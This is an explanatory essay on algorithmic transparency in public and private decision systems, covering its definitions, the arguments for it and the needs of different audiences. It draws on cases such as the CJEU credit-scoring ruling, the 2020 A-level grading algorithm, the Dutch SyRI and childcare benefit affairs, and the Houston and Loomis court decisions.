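# Algorithmic transparency as a policy goal: meaning, reasons and methods

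## What algorithmic transparency means

Algorithmic transparency means that people outside the team running an automated decision system can get usable information about the system, its use and its effects. These people include regulators, journalists, researchers and affected individuals, who are the people about whom the system makes or informs a decision. Opacity is the lack of such information. Legislators, courts and ethics bodies have adopted transparency as a goal for systems as different as a credit-scoring formula with a dozen inputs and a large language model that sorts job applications, but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

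The word "algorithmic" covers more than artificial intelligence. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies* uses the term "algorithmic tool" for AI, statistical modelling and complex algorithms, and treats how a tool is used as typically more relevant than how complex it is. The word also covers systems that do not make the final decision. In ACM Queue, Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, sorts what algorithms do into prioritising, classifying, associating and filtering, and points out that when a human makes the final decision, an algorithm has often already influenced that person.

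### One refusal and the questions it raises

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment of her credit standing by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a specialist credit-assessment company. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand. She complained, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025.

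In AI regulation, Dun & Bradstreet is the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The phone operator is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions. The customer dealt with the deployer, but the provider held much of the information she might have wanted.

| What someone can disclose | The question in this case | Who probably holds the answer |
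|---|---|---|
| Use | Did an automated system play a part in the refusal? | Operator |
| Purpose | Was the score meant to predict unpaid phone bills, or something else? | Both |
| Data | Which facts about her went in, and were they right? | Dun & Bradstreet |
| Logic | How did the system turn those facts into a score? | Dun & Bradstreet |
| Error rates | How often does the score misjudge people? | Dun & Bradstreet, with payment records from its clients |
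| Reasons | What tipped this particular decision? | Both |
| Responsibility | Who must answer for the decision and can change it? | Both |

An invented scorecard shows how these items differ. Suppose an agency gives every applicant 50 points, adds 3 for each year at the current address and subtracts 10 for each late payment, and the operator accepts anyone with 60 or more. An applicant with two years at the address and no late payments scores 56 and is refused. The logic is the formula together with the cut-off. The reason is the short stay, since two more years at the same address would bring the score to 62. If the agency has recorded the wrong moving date, the applicant will discover it only by seeing the data. The error rate can't be worked out from the formula, the reason or the applicant's data. Someone has to measure it from outcomes, which is difficult for a credit score because rejected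 applicants never get the chance to show that they would have paid.

### How published definitions differ

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) give the fullest treatment for the public sector in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI that the OECD posted online in May 2025. They say that no definition is universally accepted, and describe five things the term can mean. It can be a capacity, meaning that people inside or outside a system's development can obtain information about its logic, procedures and performance, and can test and criticise them. It can also be a principle that guides organisations, a standard for how much they should disclose and how clearly, a rule that creates rights and obligations, or an instrument such as a public list of systems.

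The differences affect what public bodies must disclose. A ministry that endorses transparency as a principle doesn't have to give anyone a particular document. France's 2016 law for a "Digital Republic", which Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena cite as an example of a rule, requires public bodies to tell a person when an individual decision about them is based on algorithmic processing. It also requires certain bodies to publish the rules that define their main algorithms.

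Of the five, the capacity definition sets the highest standard for what people can do with the information, but it has two gaps. It counts insiders, so a company whose own engineers can inspect a model would count as partly transparent even if nobody else could see anything. It also focuses on the system in general and omits the reasons for a particular decision and who must answer for it.

Diakopoulos approached the matter from journalism, where algorithms select, rank and sometimes write the news. He ran a workshop with Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism on what newsrooms could disclose, and reported in the Columbia Journalism Review that the participants had arrived at four layers:

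- the data, especially where it feeds a machine-learning process
- the model that processes the data
- the inferences, with their errors and uncertainty
- the interface, meaning how the disclosure reaches the user

This scheme is more concrete than the capacity definition, and it lists error separately. It has no layer for the reasons behind an individual decision, presumably because news readers have not applied for anything and been refused. It also omits purpose and responsibility, although Diakopoulos stresses that the people involved in a system are essential context for any disclosure.

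A third position is that "algorithmic" is the wrong adjective. To a computer scientist, an algorithm is a finite, step-by-step description of how to solve a class of problems. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, observe that writers on governance use the word far more broadly. They cite a report on algorithmic transparency that listed seven points to address, only one of which was algorithms; the others were data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. They prefer "transparency in AI" for a whole system in its setting. The objection is fair as a matter of language, since only the row on logic in the table above is about the algorithm in the strict sense. But the older phrase is established in law and policy, and "AI" leaves out simple scoring formulas that can affect a person's life just as much.

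All of these accounts allow for degrees of transparency. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena draw on later work by Diakopoulos that separates transparency about outcomes (what a system produces) from transparency about process (how the system and the people governing it work). They also describe a stricter standard of "meaningful" transparency, which depends less on the amount of information than on whether it lets an outsider assess the system's performance. The word "usable" in the definition at the start of this section reflects the same standard.

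Turning the idea into a policy requires further choices. An organisation can release information on request or publish it unprompted, or an outside examination can force its disclosure. In a report for the Tow Center, Diakopoulos adds that a disclosure policy must specify the limits of disclosure, which factors or metrics to disclose, how often to publish them, and whether to present them in a separate document or alongside the algorithm's output.

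### Explainability, interpretability, open source and accountability

Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the reasons for a system's output so that a person understands them. Some writers treat it as a part of transparency, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires information to be both accessible and easy to understand. But a system can be explainable without being transparent, or transparent without being explainable. If the agency in the scorecard example keeps its formula secret, the system is explainable but opaque. Conversely, a developer can publish the code and all the numerical weights of a large neural network, yet hardly anyone could use them to tell a rejected applicant the reasons for the decision.

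The Court of Justice addressed this problem in the phone contract case. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and how.

Interpretability is narrower than explainability, although many authors use the words interchangeably. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own steps from input to output, as with the scorecard. A model that nobody can follow this way may still be partly explainable, because a separate technique can generate reasons for its output. These reasons are an approximation and may misdescribe what the model did.

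Open source means publishing code under a licence that lets others use and modify it. This can make a simple analysis almost fully transparent. In January 2016 BuzzFeed News published an investigation into match-fixing in tennis, based on unusual swings in betting odds. Readers could click from the story to an accessible summary, then to a detailed methodology, then to the annotated source code. BuzzFeed withheld the names of the players its analysis had flagged because the statistics did not prove guilt, but a group of Stanford undergraduates collected the underlying data again, matched it against the anonymised release and named all 15. Code reveals much less about a machine-learning system, because the system's behaviour depends on the training data and the weights that training produced. The code also does not show which organisations use the system, or on whom.

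Accountability is an organisation's duty to answer for a system's decisions and to face consequences for them. People often call for transparency as a means to accountability, but publishing information does not by itself create that duty. A welfare office could publish the error rates of its fraud-detection system every month and offer no appeal. The Austrian customer's experience was closer to the opposite. She won a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed data protection law by failing to give her meaningful information, but she still did not know why the operator had turned her down, and she had to go to another court to get the ruling enforced.

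### Three sources of opacity

What a disclosure can achieve depends on why the information was missing. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*, the standard analysis, separates three kinds of opacity; Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) summarises it briefly. The first is intentional, when a company or government keeps a system secret to protect itself or its business. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read or write code. The third comes from machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Such a model may combine thousands of factors in ways that do not match human reasoning, so even its developers cannot see directly why it produced a given output.

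The remedy for deliberate secrecy is a legal duty to disclose, though not necessarily to the public. In the phone contract case, the Court of Justice held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A duty of that kind does little for people who cannot understand the information they receive. Technical illiteracy calls for plain-language explanations or layered disclosure like BuzzFeed's, where a curious reader can stop at the summary and a specialist can go on to the code. Larsson and Heintz also mention public education in computational thinking, and they cite other researchers who argue that transparency needs a "critical audience" able to use the information. In practice, that audience is often journalists, advocacy groups and regulators who read on other people's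 behalf.

Complexity is the hardest of the three, because neither releasing information about a system nor translating it into plain language removes it. The European Commission's *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes unfairness hard to establish in areas such as hiring and public benefits. Larsson and Heintz explain that harmful discrimination tends to emerge from the interaction between an algorithm and its training data and is seldom written into the code intentionally, so a review of the code is unlikely to find it. It is more useful to disclose how the system behaves, through error rates measured separately for different groups, the results of test cases, or computed explanations of single outputs. Legislators could also require interpretable models where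 the stakes are high, which would avoid the problem but might reduce accuracy.

Real systems usually combine these causes, and outsiders may be unable to tell them apart. A company that says its system is too complex to explain could be using a formula as simple as the scorecard above, and an applicant has no way of knowing whether it is until someone with access has examined the system.

### Where the idea came from

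Concern about algorithmic transparency predates the term. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required lenders who rejected an applicant because of a credit report to say so and to name the agency that supplied the report. Amendments in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitled rejected applicants to a statement of specific reasons, which is the origin of today's adverse-action notices. Lenders were adopting statistical scoring by then, so these rules applied to automated decisions almost from the start.

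European law addressed the same problem through data protection. France's 1978 data protection act gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when its results were used against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a version of this across the Union, as a right to learn the logic involved in certain automated decisions, and the GDPR kept much of the wording. The two traditions still differ in that a refusal triggers the American rules, while the processing of personal data triggers the European ones.

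"Transparency" became a fashionable word only later. Larsson and Heintz trace a steady rise in its academic use from the 1990s, when anti-corruption campaigners took it up. They argue that the word is persuasive partly because people speak of knowing as seeing, so a transparent thing sounds good before anyone has asked what it shows. The opposite metaphor is the black box, which the legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularised in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about the secret scoring and ranking systems of finance and internet companies. Pasquale called not just for more disclosure but for "qualitative transparency", which Larsson reads as a need for supervisory authorities to develop methods for governing algorithms.

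Ethics guidelines then spread the principle worldwide. When Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019, transparency was the most common principle. That same year, the EU's expert group on AI made it one of seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, quoted in Derechos Digitales' *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026), is more specific than most. It states that people should know when an algorithm has informed a decision, and should be able to obtain the reasons when the decision affects their rights and freedoms. Such texts are not directly binding. They also agree less than the survey suggests, because an organisation can endorse "transparency" without deciding what should be disclosed, to whom and when, and definitions differ on these points.

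### Three EU laws

EU law has gone further than most in turning the principle into duties, through three regulations with different triggers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers the processing of personal data by any technology. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to learn of such decision-making and to receive meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. The phone contract case concerned this provision.

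The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online intermediaries and places its heaviest duties on the largest ones. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for society, take measures against those risks and pay for independent audits. They must also give researchers access to some of their data.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by use into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices. It imposes extensive duties on documentation, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and welfare or in the safety components of regulated products. For a third level, which includes chatbots and generators of synthetic images, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI or with content it produced. Other systems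 face few new obligations. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models, which developers can build into many systems.

The Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the legislature changed the dates of several stages. The dates below follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

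| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duties to inform people about chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for older generators to mark their output |
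| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The legislature said it postponed the requirements because technical standards and national supervisors were late. The European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline, which left companies without a settled way to show compliance. The delay could exempt more systems permanently, because the high-risk requirements don't apply to systems already in use when they take effect unless the design later changes significantly. For example, a private credit agency that launches a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged can stay exempt indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply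 by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

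## The reasons given for transparency, and how well they hold

Lawrence Solum's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) distinguishes two defenses of open government. One appeals to consequences, such as less corruption, and the other to citizens' right to take part in governing themselves. The five main arguments for algorithmic transparency can be divided in the same way. The arguments from errors, accountability and trust depend on disclosure having good results, so evidence can count against them. The arguments from due process and democratic control are partly about what institutions owe people, and could hold even if disclosure made no decision more accurate.

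| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and discrimination | Automated systems make mistakes and may treat groups unequally. The organisations running them may miss or ignore these faults, which informed outsiders can find. | Outsiders should be able to examine the systems. |
| Accountability | Organisations should answer for decisions that harm people. Nobody can make them answer for conduct that stays hidden. | Organisations should disclose what their systems do and who is responsible. |
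| Due process and respect | A person facing a serious decision has a right to contest it. Contesting it requires knowing its grounds. | Affected individuals should learn the grounds. |
| Democratic control | Public systems contain policy choices. Citizens and legislators should control policy, and cannot control choices they don't know about. | Public bodies should disclose those choices. |
| Trust | Useful systems need public trust. People trust a system more when they can see how it works. | Organisations should disclose in order to earn trust. |

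### Finding errors and discrimination

In 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades as close as possible to that of earlier years, according to the Economics Observatory. Teachers submitted an expected grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but not the expected grades. It calculated a set of grades from the school's past results, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam performance, and assigned them in rank order. If this produced two A grades for a class of 20, the students ranked first and second received them, and the third got a lower grade even if the teacher had expected an A. Very small classes had too little data for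 this calculation, so their students kept the teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous.

Ofqual kept the details of its grading model secret for months. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), by the higher education think tank HEPI, says that a parliamentary committee asked Ofqual to publish them immediately and that Ofqual refused because schools could have used the model to work out their students' grades in advance. In July, Ofqual revealed which of 12 tested approaches it had chosen. It published the full method on results day, in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

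Analysts at FFT, an education data organisation, then explained why private schools had done well. These schools teach many more subjects that few students take, such as music and modern languages, so they gained most from the rule on small classes. Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* points out that the technical report mentioned independent schools only in connection with a detail of the model. FFT found the effect by combining the published rule with data on which schools taught which subjects.

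The algorithm had lowered around 40% of the A-level grades teachers had assigned, according to Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020). After an outcry, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August, four days after publishing them. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* explains that students received the teachers' grade wherever it was higher than the calculated one. Publishing the method helped critics, but it was probably not decisive, since students could tell they had lost a university place without reading a technical report.

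Earlier disclosure might have done more. In a statement to MPs that September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor (2020), admitted that the regulator had known about the advantage for small classes and had found no solution. Publication in the spring would have given schools and MPs time to propose one, or to reject the whole scheme. Taylor also maintained that the algorithm had reduced private schools' relative advantage overall. If he was right, withdrawing it increased that advantage, even though it removed another unfairness.

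In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise the most serious objection to this first argument. They argue that advocates of transparency often assume that seeing a system means understanding it. But a system's behaviour depends on the institution using it and the people responding to it, and it changes over time, so inspecting it at one moment may explain very little. They recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of only the algorithm.

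The A-level case supports the objection, because the formula alone did not reveal who would benefit. But a few analysts with relevant data worked this out within a day, and the press reported it. The argument from errors therefore still holds if disclosure covers a system's effects as well as its design, and if someone competent has a reason to examine what is disclosed.

### Holding organisations to account

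Between about 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros, and many families lost their savings or homes. Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no clear answer, and some received case files with most of the text blacked out. The authority also concealed how it chose whom to check. It used a risk-scoring model that took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch national.

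Two members of parliament, a lawyer for some of the parents, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL uncovered the affair over several years. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents, and the government resigned in January 2021. Exposure led to consequences, including compensation, but people had to force the information out, and help came too late for many families.

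The scoring model was also only part of the cause. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, such as an unpaid share of the childcare costs. The highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, and this part of the injustice continued for years even though the court's rulings were public.

Ananny and Crawford's second objection is that disclosure changes little when the people who receive the information have no power to act on it, and that repeated revelations without consequences may make people cynical. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) similarly argue in *AI and transparency* that knowing about a harm may not help if no existing law protects against it. They also warn that selective disclosure can give users a false sense of security.

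The usual reply is that information is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Economists make a related principal-agent argument that anyone who delegates a task needs some way to observe how the agent performs it. The Data Protection Authority could not have ruled against the use of nationality without finding out about it. This reply is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that disclosure serves accountability only when it reaches a body that can order a change, such as a regulator, a court or a parliament, or a press that can put pressure on one.

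### Due process and respect for the person

From 2011, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. The system compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest rating. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in three successive years 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them left.

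SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. Even their expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. The district conceded that mistakes could occur, but had told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

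In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go forward. Because each score depended on all the others, a teacher could not confirm her own without everyone's data. However, the judge did not think SAS had to reveal anything, and held that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that October, before trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The teachers did not obtain the algorithm, but according to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

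Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge received a report from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the weighting of the tool's factors as a trade secret.

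The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in the report, and could present other evidence that the scores were wrong. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings in each report, including that the weights are secret, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

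The secrecy left basic facts unsettled. Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and the court approved the use of gender without resolving the dispute. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding "a significant problem". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

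The two courts differed partly because the Houston district used its scores to push teachers out, while the Wisconsin judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. They also differed over how much a person must be able to check. In the invented credit scorecard from the previous section, an applicant who sees her inputs can spot a wrong moving date, but not a programming error that subtracts 3 points for each year at an address instead of adding them. The Wisconsin ruling protects people only against the first kind of mistake, because warning a judge that the weights are secret does not help the judge correct a wrong score.

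Due process does not require disclosure, since an organisation can comply by no longer using the score, as in Houston. Under this argument, a company can keep its secrets if its clients are willing to give up the score, but nobody may use a secret score against someone who cannot test it. Respect for the person is a separate reason for the same conclusion. Telling a teacher why she is being dismissed treats her as someone who might have an answer, and she has an interest in being treated that way even if the score turns out to be right.

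### Democratic control of public power

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, separate from the model in the childcare affair. It linked files held by municipalities, the tax authority and other agencies. The system gave people points for each risk indicator that applied to them, with more points for rarer indicators, and marked people whose total was above a cut-off as potential hits. Analysts then reviewed the hits and decided which people to report for possible investigation. The government gave one example that resembled an indicator, a person who claimed social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for a married couple.

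Choosing such indicators is a political decision, because it determines whose lives officials look into. Yet the law authorising SyRI did not specify how the model worked, and the legislative record contained only a few examples of indicators. The law permitted so many categories of data that, according to the court that later reviewed it, they covered almost all personal data. The government kept the model, the indicators and the data used in each project secret, and had no duty to tell people that the system had flagged them. It had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

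A coalition of civil rights and privacy groups sued, and the country's largest trade union joined them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court struck down the rules on SyRI because they violated the right to respect for private life. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. But it found a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of low income or a migrant background, and no way to verify whether the safeguards had removed that risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

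The court declined to order the release of the risk models, so the claimants won without seeing how SyRI worked. As in Houston, the lack of transparency was itself the legal ground for the remedy. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal.

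Solum notes that openness can also harm democratic government by slowing decisions, discouraging frank discussion and tempting officials to pander to public opinion. Publishing every indicator used to detect fraud could help people evade detection. Few voters would read a risk model, and democracies routinely let police and tax inspectors keep some of their tactics secret.

These objections are reasons against publishing everything, but democratic control does not require that. The Hague court left open the possibility that other safeguards could compensate where the public cannot see the model, and it criticised the lack of independent review before a project began. A legislature could debate a system's purpose and permitted data in public, and appoint an independent body to examine the thresholds in private. Democratic control is therefore a strong reason to disclose that a system exists,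 what it is for and what data it may use, but a weaker reason to publish the details of its operation.

### Whether transparency produces trust

Governments and companies often justify transparency as a way to win public trust, a claim researchers have tested in experiments. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), studied 103 people on an online course who graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted these peer grades to correct for harsh, generous or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly varied how much information students received about their final grade, then asked how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. He averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

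| What students saw | Average trust when the grade was lower than expected | Average trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the explanation, the original peer grades and how the algorithm had changed them | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all students, transparency had no significant effect on trust. Among disappointed students, a short explanation raised trust to the level of the other students, but further detail lowered it again. Kizilcec concludes that designers should avoid giving too little or too much information. The finding is suggestive at best, because the 103 participants were divided among six groups, with about 17 in each.

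Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a scholar of public administration, asked 897 people in the Netherlands to consider two imaginary decisions: a refused visa and a search of someone's home over suspected welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the person received an explanation. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a review for the Open Government Partnership, reports that explanations made the algorithm seem more trustworthy in both scenarios. Access had a weaker effect, and only in the welfare scenario. The review also describes a survey experiment by Schiff and colleagues with 1,460 American adults, in which a lack of transparency reduced trust in government, though evidence of bias reduced it more. Participants in both studies judged invented cases in which they had no personal stake.

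More recent work shows that disclosure can also reduce trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI in their work, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who did not. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI, so an organisation that expects exposure may prefer to disclose first. These experiments tested only the disclosure that AI was used, while Grimmelikhuijsen's tested explanations and access, which may account for much of the difference in results.

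Disclosure can also affect the behaviour of the people being assessed. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that telling people their algorithmic scores could push their behaviour towards the scores, even when the scores were wrong. *From Opacity to Transparency*, which concerns job interviews assessed by AI, weighs a possible reduction in candidates' stress against the risk of encouraging opportunism.

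The experiments also don't show whether any gain in trust is deserved. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same disclosure to an accurate system and a faulty one, and see whether participants trust the accurate one more. Kizilcec used a single grading algorithm, and his explanation described it as a correction for unfair graders. The same words could have reassured students about an adjustment that made their grades worse. The fuller version lowered trust, but it was the only one that gave students the means to notice such a problem, so some of their distrust may have been justified.

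Aula and Erkkilä observe that the aim of trust also conflicts with that of accountability, because promoting trust means seeking public acceptance, and people can trust those who do not deserve it. An organisation that discloses information to win trust has a motive to leave out its error rates. Defenders of the trust argument can answer that they mean well-placed trust, which honest disclosure will build over time. That is a better aim, but it makes their argument depend on the other arguments for transparency, because people have good reason to trust a system when someone can find its errors and make its owner correct them. By this standard, transparency also succeeds when it leads people to distrust a bad system.

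### Whether algorithms face a higher standard than people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object that many demands for transparency hold algorithms to a standard that no human decision-maker meets. People have limited insight into their own decisions, and the reasons they give are often reconstructed afterward. Courts and employers nevertheless accept explanations in terms of beliefs, aims and evidence, without asking for an account of the neurons involved. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithmic decisions should be explained at the same everyday level, and that requiring a full account of a model's inner workings is a double standard.

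The law tolerates a good deal of opacity in human decisions. Solum points out that even a criminal defendant may not observe the jury's deliberations, and that appeal judges confer in strict secrecy. In the Wisconsin case, nobody could test the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, just as Loomis could not test the tool's weights.

One reply is that human decisions have other protections. Jurors hear evidence in open court after lawyers have questioned the witnesses, and judges usually give reasons that a higher court can review. Scale matters too, because a faulty model can repeat its mistake in more cases than one biased official handles. Software is also easier to examine, since a tester can run the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a judge. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) accept that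 the standards differ and argue that the difference is justified for some kinds of decision.

The charge of a double standard is therefore most persuasive against rules that would ban any model whose internal workings nobody can fully explain. It has little force against the Houston teachers, who wanted to check a calculation. The judge in their case relied on a 1982 ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, and the appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to test them independently. That case involved no algorithm, and the Houston judge applied the same standard to the teachers' scores.

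## What regulators, affected individuals and the public each need to see

An organisation needs to know who will use information, and for what, before it can decide what to disclose. The Houston teachers wanted to check their own scores. A regulator looking for discrimination in the same system would have needed everyone's scores, and a parent might only have asked whether the ratings improved teaching.

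In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023. He also asked how many referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, the legal term for traits such as sex, race and disability. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answered that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates.

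Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing an AI model to help select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The claims are for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The two statements can both be true, since a review is not a fraud investigation and the test may have begun after the answer. But although Spencer's question seems precise, the answer did not reveal the model.

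### One fraud tool and three audiences

An invented example shows what each audience could do with figures like those Spencer requested. Suppose a welfare office pays 100,000 claimants. A tool scores every claim, and the office suspends payment on the 5,000 highest-scoring claims until a caseworker has reviewed them.

| Claimants | Number | Suspended | Error or fraud found | Suspended although the claim was correct |
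|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 20,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 1,750 |
| Born in the country | 80,000 | 3,000 | 750 | 2,250 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A regulator, such as a data protection authority or an equality body, asks whether the system is lawful. The office wrongly suspended 8.75% of claimants born abroad and 2.8% of the others, and this threefold difference gives the regulator a reason to investigate. To find the cause, inspectors need the model, the data, the past scores and the office's reasons for choosing the cut-off. They also need to know how many errors the tool missed in each group, which nobody knows yet because caseworkers reviewed only the high-scoring claims. A regulator with sufficient powers can make the office review a random sample of the other 95,000 claims, and can then order it to change the tool or stop using it.

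One of the 4,000 people wrongly suspended is a woman whose former partner still appears at her address in an old record. To get her payments restored, she needs details of her own case rather than group figures: that a tool selected her claim, which record counted against her, what evidence would correct it, and how and by when to appeal. She can then correct the record, contest the suspension, and adapt by reporting future changes promptly. Timing matters more to her than to the other audiences, because an explanation that arrives after the appeal deadline is of little use. Another claimant might use the same kind of information to hide a partner who does live with them.

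The public has to judge whether the office should use the tool at all. Voters and legislators need to know its purpose, its cost, how much money it recovers and how many people it harms, ideally compared with the results of choosing claims at random. They should also know that the office stops payments before the review. That is a policy choice separate from the algorithm, and reversing it would spare the 4,000 people most of the harm.

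| | Regulator | Affected individual | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the system lawful? | Is this decision right, and what can I do about it? | Should the system exist, and on what terms? |
| Content | Model, data, cut-offs, past scores, test results, outcomes by group | Use of the tool, the personal data that counted, main reasons, how to appeal | Purpose, types of data, costs and benefits, error rates, outcomes by group, who is responsible |
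| Form | Technical files, access to the system, staff to question | Short notice in plain language, with a person to contact | Published summary with figures that others can reuse |
| Timing | Before launch, after major changes and on demand | With the decision, well before any deadline | Before adoption, then at regular intervals |
| Confidentiality | Sees trade secrets and personal data, and must protect them | Private to that person, without other people's data | Open to everyone, without personal data or details that would help people evade detection |
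| Remedy | Order to change or stop, or a fine | Correction, appeal, compensation | Political pressure, new legislation, elections |

### When a disclosure reaches the wrong audience

If the office gave the suspended woman its source code, she might eventually find the line that adds points for a second adult, but she still wouldn't know that her own file lists one. If the score also depends on how she compares with other claimants, she would need their data too. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* argues that Facebook's News Feed presents the same problem. Personalisation places each user's data in relation to other people's, so the algorithm reveals nothing without that data, and handing it over would violate users' privacy. The office can show everyone's records to an inspector bound by confidentiality, but not to a claimant.

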